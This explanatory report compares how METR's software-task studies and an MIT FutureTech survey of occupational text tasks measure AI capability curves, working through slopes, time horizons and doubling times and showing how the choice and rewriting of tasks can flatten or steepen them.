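# How the choice of tasks changes measured AI capability curves

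## What a capability curve measures, and where two studies disagree

A capability curve shows how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. Human time gives researchers a common scale for comparing older and newer systems. Ordinary test scores don't, because new systems soon solve nearly everything in a test, their successors are given a harder one, and the two percentages can't be compared directly. To draw the curve, an evaluator collects tasks, finds out how long each takes a qualified person, has the AI system attempt them all, and plots its success rate against the human time. The curve usually falls because systems tend to fail more often at tasks that take people longer.

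Studies disagree about how steeply the curve falls. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems, finds a steep fall on software tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in early 2025, completed almost every task that takes a programmer half a minute or less, but succeeded in only 4% of its attempts at research-engineering tasks that take eight hours.

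*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, finds that AI success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Experienced workers judged AI answers to text tasks from across the US economy and accepted 60% of them as usable without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered that rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

### From success rates to a curve

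Task duration is the measured or estimated time a qualified human needs to complete a task, not the time the AI system takes. Durations in these studies range from seconds to days, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the duration by the same factor.

The vertical axis needs a similar adjustment. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a straight line through them sooner or later runs out of room. Log-odds have no such limits. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a system that succeeds four times out of five has odds of four to one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

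log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 80% has 1.39, and a rate of 20% has −1.39. The same change in log-odds moves the probability much less near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the range. One extra point raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%.

The logistic curve is what results from assuming that the log-odds of success change in a straight line with the logarithm of duration:

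log-odds of success = height + slope × log10( duration / 1 hour )

The height is the system's log-odds of success on a one-hour task. The slope is the change in log-odds when task duration rises tenfold. It is normally negative, and a steep curve has a slope far below zero. Converting the log-odds back to probabilities turns the straight line into a falling S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the top and bottom and steepest where the probability of success is 50%.

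Both groups fit curves of this form. Mertens and colleagues use base-10 logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's version with base-2 logarithms, so its coefficient is the slope per doubling of duration. Because 10 is about 2 to the power 3.32, the slope per tenfold increase is about 3.32 times the slope per doubling.

The 50% time horizon is the task duration at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, which is where the log-odds are zero. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is not the time an AI system can work by itself, though people often read it that way, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

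### A worked example

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 tasks at each of three durations and succeeds at 88 of the six-minute tasks, 60 of the one-hour tasks and 20 of the ten-hour tasks. The last column of the table gives the success rates predicted by the line fitted below. The data are invented, and the calculations are my own.

| Task duration | log10 (duration / 1 hour) | Success rate | Log-odds | Fitted success rate |
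|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | −1 | 88% | 1.99 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 60% | 0.41 | 58% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 20% | −1.39 | 21% |

The log-odds fall by 1.59 over the first tenfold rise in duration and by 1.79 over the second. A least-squares line fitted to three evenly spaced points falls by the average of the two drops, so its slope is −1.69. On this line, each tenfold rise in duration divides the odds of success by about 5.4. The line's height at the middle point is the average of the three log-odds, 0.34.

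The line is at 0.34 at one hour and falls by 1.69 for every tenfold increase in task length, so it reaches zero after 0.34/1.69 = 0.20 of a tenfold step. Ten to the power 0.20 is 1.58, so the 50% time horizon is 1.58 hours, or about 95 minutes. Researchers instead fit the curve to the individual attempts by logistic regression, because averaging log-odds doesn't work when a success rate is exactly 0% or 100% and its log-odds are infinite. On the invented data, logistic regression gives almost the same answer, with a slope of −1.70 and a horizon of 97 minutes.

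The same line gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% it is about 14 minutes, 6.6 times shorter than at 50%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formula in which this ratio depends only on the slope, and the formula also gives 6.6 for the invented system. The ratio is a convenient check on a published curve, because a larger ratio means a flatter curve. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the invented curve is a little flatter than those METR typically fits to single systems.

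When a fitted horizon gives a model a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks, that figure is an average, and the model's chance on any one of those tasks may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Evidently, something other than duration separates the easy tasks from the hard ones.

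The horizon also depends on statistical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The straight line is also an assumption, and its single slope averages over ranges where difficulty rises faster or slower. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between two and 30 minutes of human time, while difficulty rises almost linearly elsewhere.

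### Two quantities that share the name "slope"

The slope describes how one system's success falls as tasks get longer, at one moment in time. Writers also use the word for the rise of capability over calendar time. Kwa and colleagues use "slope" for the coefficient of the success-duration curve in their comparison with the statistics of school testing, and for the year-to-year trend in time horizons in their discussion of forecasts. It is clearer to keep "slope" for the curve and to call the trend a growth rate.

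METR estimates the growth rate in two steps. It first fits a success-duration curve to each system and reads off the horizon, then regresses the logarithm of the horizons on the systems' release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in the first step. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis of the same data, describes the steps separately and also places the "slope" in the second. The usual summary of the growth rate is the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon at a fixed success rate doubles. Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days, or about seven months, for systems released between 2019 and 2025.

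The invented system shows how the horizon can change without the slope. If its developer releases a successor 207 days later with the same slope of −1.69 but a horizon of 190 minutes instead of 95, the whole curve moves right by a factor of two and stays equally steep. Success on one-hour tasks rises from 58% to 70% (own arithmetic).

A disagreement about the slope still affects estimates of the speed of progress. To convert a gain in success into a gain in horizon, one has to know how much task duration changes for each point of log-odds, and that depends on the slope.

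### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues use "crashing waves" for a steep curve and "rising tides" for a flat one. When the curve is steep, most tasks at any moment are either short enough that the system nearly always succeeds or long enough that it nearly always fails, and an improvement moves the narrow band in between. When the curve is flat, an improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. In *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens explained the difference to Murray by describing a beach, where a crashing wave suddenly knocks a few people over while a rising tide brings the water up around everyone.

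Two more invented systems illustrate the mechanism. Both succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, one with a slope of −3 and the other with a slope of −0.3. For a new version of each, the log-odds of success are one point higher at every task duration (own arithmetic).

| Task duration | Steep curve, before and after | Flat curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% → 98% | 57% → 79% |
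| 1 hour | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% |
| 10 hours | 5% → 12% | 43% → 67% |

The gain in log-odds is the same throughout. On the steep curve, most of it has little effect on success rates, because they are already near 100% on six-minute tasks and still near 0% on ten-hour tasks. On the flat curve, success rates at every duration are close to 50%, where a given gain in log-odds raises them most.

The two curves describe very different situations for someone whose work consists of ten-hour tasks. On the steep curve, the system is of almost no use to her before the improvement and of little use after it. Her own experience gives her little warning of the releases that will change this, so she would have to watch how the system does on shorter tasks. On the flat curve, the system already produces acceptable work four times in ten, so she can see it improving. But she also has fewer other kinds of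 work to move to, because the system is improving at tasks of other lengths too. For policy, Mertens and colleagues conclude that gradual change gives governments and workers several years to adapt, and that broad change leaves few kinds of text-based work untouched.

The contrast concerns which tasks improve together. A steep curve does not by itself make change fast. For a system to go from 5% to 95% success on a ten-hour task, its log-odds of success must rise by 5.9, whatever the slope of its curve (own arithmetic). The number of months this takes depends on how quickly log-odds rise over calendar time. The sudden shock in the crashing-waves picture requires both a steep curve and a horizon that grows quickly.

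A rising tide can also be fast. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. When they compared leading models from 2025 with those from the previous two years, the newer curve was higher by nearly the same amount at all task durations, as expected of a rising tide.

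What counts as an equal improvement also matters. If both invented systems had doubled their time horizons instead of gaining a point of log-odds, success on one-hour tasks would have risen from 50% to 71% on the steep curve but only from 50% to 52% on the flat one.

### The tasks or the systems?

Mertens and colleagues tested models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and METR's original study covers releases from 2019 to early 2025. Because these periods overlap, it is hard to attribute the gap to the groups testing wholly different generations of AI. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model, and even the steeper curves were much flatter than METR's. But METR gave its models tools and let them work through many steps, whereas Mertens and colleagues asked for a single written answer.

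The larger difference is in task composition, the mix of tasks in a test set by source, subject, length and scoring method. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores them. The MIT tasks come from hundreds of ordinary occupations, and people with experience in the job score them.

A capability curve is defined relative to a distribution of tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition, the success rate at one hour is the average over one-hour tasks drawn from a particular distribution. A different distribution can change the average at every duration, even if the AI system stays the same. Kwa and colleagues likewise caution that their own measure, the time horizon, is always relative to a domain, a distribution of tasks and the skill of the people who supplied the task times.

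So the steep curve and the flat curve could both be accurate, each for its own tasks. In that case, neither would show how AI success depends on the length of work in general, and a forecaster would first have to establish which set of tasks the work in question resembles. Part of the gap could also come from differences between the AI systems, from how the two groups ran them, or from errors in the human times.

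## The two slopes in the same units, and what they do to doubling times

METR's average slope per tenfold increase in task duration is about seven times as steep as MIT's. This difference explains why time horizons double faster on the MIT tasks even though the odds of success have risen faster on METR's.

### The MIT slope

Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to 60,845 worker ratings of answers from 41 AI models. Its slope is −0.27 log-odds per tenfold increase in task duration, with a standard error of 0.017. Starting from the average success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in duration lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.14 and the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, to 53.4%. The fitted rate falls from about 65% for half-hour tasks to 52% for 50-hour tasks, a hundredfold increase in duration (own arithmetic).

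Stricter standards hardly change the slope. The workers scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits, 8 means as good as an average worker's output and 9 means better. If only scores of 8 and 9 count as success, the slope is −0.26, and if only a 9 counts, it is −0.21. Controlling for various combinations of rater characteristics, AI model and occupation gives slopes between −0.17 and −0.25.

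In the preliminary version that Mertens and colleagues posted in April 2026, the slope was −0.31 and the loss was 7.6 points, based on 17,205 ratings. The ratings added since then have a flatter slope. Raters saw the five answers to a task in a fixed order until early February and in random order after that. In the July data, the slope is −0.36 for the fixed-order ratings and −0.24 for the random-order ratings, which make up almost four-fifths of the total. The order itself probably explains little of the difference, because the pooled slope barely moved, to −0.26, when Mertens and colleagues corrected the early scores for each answer's position. The mix of occupations also changed between the two versions.

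A pooled slope can be flatter than the curve of any single system in the pool. Strong systems still succeed at durations where weak ones already fail, so the average across systems declines gently even if each system's own curve is steep. The MIT data show little sign of this. Giving every model its own height while keeping a common slope changed the slope only from −0.24 to −0.25 (both figures include controls for the raters). The April version mentioned separate fits for each model without showing them and warned that the sample was small. The July version plots every curve, and with few exceptions the individual curves aren't systematically steeper than the pooled one. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) do have a somewhat steeper slope than smaller models, −0.32 against −0.23.

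### METR's slope

METR fits each AI system separately, so pooling systems doesn't affect its slopes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which extends the time horizon to other kinds of test, gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the systems and tasks in the original study. The slope is positive because METR subtracts the logarithm of task duration from the logarithm of the horizon, but the curve still falls as tasks get longer.

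Elsewhere in the same work, METR explains that a slope of 0.25 means a 1.28-fold change in the odds when a task's length doubles. Since e to the power 0.25 is about 1.28, the slope must be in natural log-odds per doubling. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.32 doublings, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is 2.0 per tenfold increase, or −2.0 in the sign convention used here.

A slope of −2.0 implies that the 50% horizon is 5.0 times the 80% horizon (own arithmetic), which is consistent with the published ratios of between four and six from Kwa and colleagues. If anything, the average slope is slightly too flat. METR explains in its correction note that the fitting mistake it fixed in March 2026 had penalized steep slopes, making every curve a little too shallow.

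Individual systems' slopes can differ from the average. On METR's revised task suite, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. That ratio of about ten implies a slope of −1.4 (own arithmetic). The curve is this flat partly because the model failed a few very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve would make such failures nearly impossible, so the fit flattens the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. Those values imply a slope of −2.1 or steeper, close to METR's average (own arithmetic).

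Despite such cases, one slope describes METR's systems fairly well. METR compared several versions of its model by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The version with a single slope for all systems predicted best, which suggests that much of the variation between the fitted slopes is noise.

### The figure of −1.08

Mertens and colleagues compare their own slope with −1.08, which they obtained by re-estimating the curve from METR's data. They do not state the base of the logarithm or whether the estimate pools all AI systems. They call −1.08 the "full sample" figure, but they contrast it with a slope of −0.99 after excluding the shortest tasks, so "full" refers to the tasks and does not show whether all systems are included.

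The −1.08 could be a slope per tenfold increase in task duration, like the paper's own −0.27. The main evidence for this reading is a simulation in the paper, which starts from a true slope of −1.08 and adds random errors to the task durations to find how large the errors must be to flatten the slope to −0.27. This comparison only makes sense if both slopes have the same unit. But a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase implies a 50% horizon 19 times the 80% horizon (own arithmetic), far outside the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found for single systems. On this reading, the estimate almost certainly comes from one curve fitted to many systems. METR's horizons doubled every 207 days for about six years, a rise of more than a thousandfold, and a single curve fitted to systems that far apart has to be much flatter than their individual curves.

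The slope of −1.08 may instead be in natural-log units, which measure the fall in log-odds when duration rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. METR's correction note uses these units, as its formula for converting a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon shows. The slope would then be −2.5 per tenfold increase in duration, and the 50% horizon would be 3.6 times the 80% horizon. That slope is a little steeper than METR's average and would describe single systems, but the simulation would then have compared slopes in different units.

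The per-tenfold, pooled reading fits the paper better, though nothing in it confirms this. METR's slope is four times as steep as MIT's on the first reading and nine times on the second. With METR's own average, it is about seven times as steep. That is the better comparison for individual systems, because pooling hardly changes the MIT slope but can change METR's a great deal.

The table puts the estimates on one scale. Apart from the slopes in their published units, the entries are own arithmetic.

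| Curve | Slope per tenfold | Slope per doubling | Each doubling divides the odds by | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, all models, April 2026 | −0.31 | −0.09 | 1.10 | about 30,000 |
| MIT, all models, July 2026 | −0.27 | −0.08 | 1.08 | about 140,000 |
| MIT, leading models, July 2026 | −0.31 | −0.09 | 1.10 | about 32,000 |
| METR's cut-off | −0.83 | −0.25 | 1.28 | 47 |
| METR's data, −1.08 read as per tenfold | −1.08 | −0.33 | 1.38 | 19 |
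| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −0.41 | 1.5 | 10 |
| METR, average of systems | −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.82 | 5.0 |
| METR's data, −1.08 read in natural-log units | −2.5 | −0.75 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

### When a horizon stops being meaningful

METR leaves a test out of its main analysis if more than half of the AI systems on it have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. It excluded tests of video understanding under this rule, as longer videos made the questions only slightly harder. METR suggests that a plain percentage score may be more informative for such tests.

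The MIT slope of 0.08 per doubling is about a third of the cut-off. Even the steepest slope among the survey's 22 job families, 0.12, is less than half the cut-off. METR applies its rule to single systems, while the MIT slope is pooled across models, but there is little reason in the model-by-model fits to expect a different result.

Suppose an evaluator estimates a system's success rate at 55% when it is really 50%. With METR's average slope, the 50% horizon comes out 26% too long. With the MIT slope, the same error makes it 5.5 times too long (own arithmetic), because that slope is much flatter.

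The horizons also look odd. The pooled MIT curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at about two and a half seconds (own arithmetic). Only about one in a hundred tasks in the survey takes less than six minutes, so the 80% horizon is extrapolated far beyond the data. These two horizons are of little use for planning work. "Accepted about 60% of the time, a little less on long tasks" describes the same curve much better.

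### From slope to doubling time

To estimate the speed of progress, Mertens and colleagues restricted the data to leading models from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, which left 31,596 ratings. They then let the height of the curve rise by a constant amount for each year of release date:

log-odds = height + gain × years − S × log10( duration )

S is the slope per tenfold increase, without its minus sign, and the gain is the yearly rise in log-odds at a fixed duration. The estimates are 0.308 for S and 0.411 for the gain.

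Doubling the duration costs S × log10(2) of log-odds, so the horizon has doubled once newer systems have gained that much:

gain × years = S × log10(2)

doubling time in years = log10(2) × S / gain

The MIT estimates give a doubling time of 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months, which matches the reported figure. The success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so 50% and 80% horizons double equally fast.

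The formula assumes that the slope stays constant as the curve rises. When the authors let the slope vary with release date, they found no significant change. METR also found similar slopes for weaker and stronger systems on its own tasks.

Because S is in the numerator, a flatter curve shortens the doubling time even if systems improve no faster. If the leading models had gained the same 0.411 a year on tasks with METR's average slope, the doubling time would have been about 17.5 months instead of 2.7 (own arithmetic).

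In the April version of the MIT paper, for example, Mertens and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.8 months (90% confidence interval 2.9 to 4.6). The slope for leading models was −0.387 and the gain was 0.369 a year. In the July version, the doubling time fell to 2.7 months. The flatter July slope alone would have reduced it to 3.0 months, and the larger gain accounts for the rest. So about two-thirds of the apparent acceleration, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the slope (own arithmetic).

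METR had the same problem. Many tests publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate a slope, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6. It checked this assumption on LiveCodeBench, which has separate scores for easy, medium and hard competitive programming problems. The real slope there is much steeper, so assuming 0.6 made the horizons too long at high scores and made them seem to grow faster than they did in the full fit.

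### METR's growth in log-odds

Running the formula backwards gives the yearly gain in log-odds on METR's tasks:

gain = log10(2) × S / doubling time in years

With METR's average slope, the numerator is 0.6. The doubling time of 207 days over 2019 to 2025 then gives a gain of 1.06 a year. METR also found signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024, which gives 1.8 a year. METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months and a gain of 2.1 a year. Even with the flatter slope of Claude Opus 4.6, that gain would be 1.4.

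| Estimate | S per tenfold | Yearly gain in log-odds | Doubling time | A 50% success rate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, leading models, July 2026 | 0.308 | 0.411 | 2.7 months | 60% |
| MIT's gain with METR's slope | 2.0 | 0.411 | 17.5 months | 60% |
| METR, 2019–2025 | 2.0 | 1.06 | 6.8 months | 74% |
| METR, pace of 2024 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4 months | 86% |
| METR, nine months after the paper | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 months | 89% |

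METR's gains, the combination of MIT's gain with METR's slope, and the last column are this report's own calculations. Log-odds rose 2.5 to 5 times as fast on METR's tasks as on MIT's, although MIT's doubling time is the shortest of the estimates. If METR's tasks had MIT's slope for leading models and kept their log-odds gain of 1.8 a year, their horizon would double every 19 days.

Mertens and colleagues' doubling time is at the fast end of existing estimates, as they say, but that doesn't mean AI was improving faster at office work than at software. If a system succeeded on half of the one-hour tasks in METR's suite in 2024, its successor a year later would probably succeed on most of them. On the MIT tasks, the success rate rose by ten percentage points over the same year.

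### Success rates as a measure of speed

The MIT study does not recommend its own doubling time as the main measure of speed, because doubling time depends on the slope. In the extreme case of an almost flat curve, a tiny upward shift makes hardly any more work automatable, yet the doubling time is very short. With a slope of −0.01 and a gain of 0.01 a year, success on a task rises from 50% to 50.25% in a year, while the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (own arithmetic), faster than METR's estimate for 2024.

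They prefer the change in success rates at a fixed duration, which they also express as the time the failure rate takes to halve. They calculate this halving time from the middle of their period, comparing the fitted failure rate in December 2024 with the rate one year later. It ranges from 2.19 years for five-minute tasks to 2.76 years for 24-hour tasks, and success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. In April, the halving times were 2.4 to 3.2 years.

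If the trend continued, by 2030 leading models would complete most tasks in the survey at the minimum acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow. The forecast also assumes that the logistic curve holds at success rates higher than almost any in the data, although another common curve gave similar results.

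The two measures can rank the same progress in opposite orders, as the stricter quality standards show:

| Standard | Doubling time | Failure-rate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 2.7 months | 2.19–2.76 years |
| At least average-worker quality | 2.4 months | 2.32–3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker | 1.6 months | 3.16–4.51 years |

Mertens and colleagues write that progress is faster at the higher standards. Doubling times are shorter there, but the failure rate takes longer to halve. The underlying gains are probably similar. In log-odds, models from 2025 lead older ones by 0.36 at the lowest standard and 0.41 at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. The doubling time is shorter at the highest standard because the curve is flatter, and the halving time is longer because the success rate starts lower. Each year, the failure rate falls by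 a fraction roughly equal to the gain in log-odds times the success rate, so it falls slowly when success is rare.

For the same reason, a single halving time summarises a flat curve well but a steep one badly. On the MIT tasks, where the curve is flat, success rates are similar at all durations and so are halving times. The failure rate there takes about three years to halve when success starts at 50% (own arithmetic). On METR's tasks, where the curve is steep and the gain is 1.8 a year, the failure rate halves in about six and a half months when success starts at 50%, but takes about three years when success starts at 5%.

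Doubling times have one advantage over success rates. In the model that Mertens and colleagues use to justify the logistic curve, random influences unrelated to duration also affect whether an attempt succeeds. More of this randomness shrinks the slope and the yearly gain by the same factor, which cancels in the doubling time because that is the slope divided by the yearly gain. Raters who disagree about what counts as acceptable could have roughly this effect. The figures are compatible with this. METR's slope is 6.5 times that of MIT's leading models and its gain at the 2024 pace is 4.4 times theirs, so the doubling times are fairly close, at four months for METR and 2.7 for MIT. Random errors in task duration don't cancel, because they flatten the slope while leaving the yearly gain almost unchanged, which makes the doubling time too short.

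## Where the tasks come from and what that selects

No one can test an AI system on all human work, so researchers choose a source of tasks, discard what they can't use and often rewrite the rest. METR used software problems whose solutions a program can check. Mertens and colleagues turned official descriptions of American jobs into written scenarios. Both groups excluded a great deal of work before testing any AI system, and there is little reason to think that AI would have done equally well on it.

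### When selection changes the slope

Take all the tasks of one duration that an evaluator could have used. An AI system would succeed at some of them and fail at others. Let a be the share of the would-be successes that end up in the test set, and b the share of the would-be failures. Selection then multiplies the odds of success by a/b:

log-odds in the test set = log-odds before selection + ln( a / b )

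If a/b is the same at every duration, the whole curve moves up or down and keeps its slope. If a/b rises with duration, selection favours success more strongly among long tasks, and the curve becomes flatter. If a/b falls with duration, the curve becomes steeper.

For example, suppose a screen keeps 80% of the would-be successes and 40% of the would-be failures, whatever the duration. The odds of success double, so a success rate of 50% becomes 67%, and the slope does not change. The time horizon gets longer, by far more on a flat curve like MIT's than on a steep one like METR's. Now suppose the screen still keeps 80% of the successes, but keeps 40% of the failures among one-hour tasks and only 10% among ten-hour tasks. The log-odds rise by 0.69 at one hour and by 2.08 at ten hours, which would flatten METR's average slope from −2.0 to −0.6 (own arithmetic).

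Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between the two slopes. Suppose occupational text work had METR's average slope before anyone selected from it. For selection to flatten that slope from −2.0 to −0.27, a/b would have to grow by a factor of 5.6 with every tenfold increase in duration, or by a factor of about 32 between half-hour and 50-hour tasks. An evaluator who kept every half-hour task would have to discard 97% of the failures among the 50-hour tasks and none of the successes (own arithmetic).

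### METR's software tasks

METR's original suite has 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are the software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds. METR staff wrote them because their existing tasks took at least about a minute, which was too long for early models such as GPT-2. The model only has to answer a simple prompt. In one task, it picks which of four files, including credentials.txt and main.py, is most likely to contain a password. In others, it fills in a missing word of code or does a bit of arithmetic. The staff wrote 71 tasks before running any model on them, so that AI results could not influence the writing, then dropped those that more than one human tester had failed.

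The middle of the range comes from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which METR also developed. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. Each HCAST task consists of instructions, starting materials such as code or documentation, and a program that computes the score. METR designed most of them to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, unlike some AI tests whose makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

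RE-Bench supplies seven research-engineering problems of about eight hours each. In one, the agent receives a program that fine-tunes a language model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

On HCAST and RE-Bench, the agent works in a virtual machine where it can run Python and shell commands. It sees the result of each command before choosing the next, and continues until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance. The human testers worked in the same environment. The table gives average success rates for three OpenAI models.

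| Source | Human time | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1–30 seconds | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| HCAST | 1 minute–30 hours | 0% | 23% | 54% |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Task source and duration are hard to separate in METR's curve. Every task of 30 seconds or less comes from SWAA, so the shortest tasks are multiple-choice and fill-in questions, while the rest are open-ended technical problems. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in the success rate where the two types meet.

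METR also filtered short tasks more strictly than long ones. It dropped a short SWAA task if more than one tester failed it. For the whole suite, it required only that at least one person had completed each task, and testers often failed the longer tasks more than half the time. Hard tasks were therefore more likely to stay in if they were long, which makes the curve steeper. The effect is probably small, because the SWAA rule removed only five tasks. Mertens and colleagues also found METR's slope nearly as steep without the shortest tasks.

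Requiring tasks to be scored automatically rules out work whose quality takes judgement to assess, and it restricts the form an answer can take. METR's tasks also involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, and few of them penalize a single mistake. The environment typically changes only when the agent changes it.

METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, hidden scoring criteria or no way to check an answer before submitting it. The average task had 3.2 signs, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. After accounting for task length, each additional sign was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. METR picked the signs partly because it expected them to trouble AI systems, so the effect may be smaller for other kinds of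 difficulty.

Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and METR had very few short tasks with a high messiness score. If software work in general follows this pattern, preferring clean tasks mainly removes long tasks that AI systems would fail. METR's curve would then be flatter than the curve for ordinary software work. This selection would narrow the gap between METR and MIT.

A preference for self-contained tasks can have the opposite effect. METR's tasks require much less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. Kwa and colleagues also tried three models on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, chosen without regard to whether a program could score them. One issue called for simple comments in ten files. The code's maintainers took less than five minutes, but the models failed all of about 30 attempts. Leaving out jobs like this removes failures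 on short tasks and makes the curve steeper, at least if insiders supply the task times. An outside contractor needed 93 minutes for the same issue, which would place it among the longer tasks.

Changing the details of a task can make it take longer for people but easier for AI. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the names of the files and folders, and gave a vaguer description of where to look. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, yet o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original wording had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly. A single example can't show which way such details usually shift a capability curve.

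### MIT's written scenarios

Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into short task statements, such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes."

They first looked for work that AI could plausibly help with. For each of 18,786 statements, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model would save a worker of average expertise. They kept the 11,768 statements (63%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. This test excludes work such as surgery or hands-on equipment repair, but it is loose enough that a largely physical task can pass because of the paperwork it involves.

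If GPT-4's estimates are reasonably accurate, the screen raises the curve by removing tasks where a language model would be of little use. Its effect on the slope is less clear. The threshold is a percentage of the time a task takes, so the rule is no stricter for long tasks than for short ones. The screen would flatten the curve only if GPT-4 were better at spotting unsuitable work among the long tasks, and it would have to be enormously better to turn a slope like METR's into one like MIT's.

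GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each remaining statement, each no longer than 150 words. In one scenario for the restaurant statement, the payment system has broken down and a table of five wants three separate checks. The model has to apply a happy-hour discount, a free dish, a gift card and different tax rates for food and alcohol. Workers estimated that this would take five minutes. One of the rejected answers charged twice for the same plate of calamari.

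GPT-5 also checked that each scenario represented a meaningful part of the original task, that it could be completed using text alone, and that the prompt contained all the information needed. When a scenario failed, GPT-5 tried again, up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it could not produce enough valid scenarios. That left 11,536 tasks with 69,216 scenarios. The July 2026 results cover 6,648 of those tasks and 12,078 of the scenarios.

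This step replaces existing tasks with new ones rather than just choosing among them, so the calculation with a and b doesn't limit how much it can bend the curve. Long tasks change the most. In one scenario, for a task that takes a worker a week, a factory with 1,200 employees wants a nine-month training programme for future supervisors. The scenario specifies a budget, two sites, three shifts and a unionised workforce, and the programme must include selection criteria, mentoring, job rotations and a way to measure results. A person would presumably spend much of the week finding out what the managers and the union would accept, but the model only has to describe a programme in at most 700 words.

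The instructions to GPT-5 also required that a good answer fit within three pages, so a five-minute task and a one-week task call for texts of roughly similar length. This excludes work that takes long because it produces a lot, such as a complete manual or a large piece of software. Week-long tasks can still enter the survey, but they give the model not many more chances to go wrong than hour-long tasks do, which probably flattens the curve.

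Mertens and colleagues argue the opposite about the 700-word limit. If long tasks need longer answers, the limit should hurt AI most on those tasks and make the curve steeper. They add that 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them. But the models knew the limit in advance and were told to write less where possible, so the short answers don't show how much they would have written without those instructions. The limit could both lower the quality of answers to long tasks and give workers less to find wrong with them. The survey includes no answers written without the limit, so it can't separate the two effects.

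Putting all the information into the prompt also removes a difficulty that remains in METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents often failed to look for information available to them. For example, agents given software documentation typically guessed how the software worked and consulted the documentation only after an error. This can't happen in the MIT survey, where the model has no tools and nothing to look up. Longer jobs probably involve more searching. If so, providing the information in advance helps most on long tasks, which again flattens the curve.

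Workers made the last check. Mertens and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people with at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each participant chose a task from a list for that occupation, read a scenario, and had to confirm that it was understandable, realistic and representative of the task. If the participant did not confirm this, the researchers removed the scenario and showed another. After rating the answers, participants said whether they had enough information to judge them, and the researchers discarded the data of those who said no.

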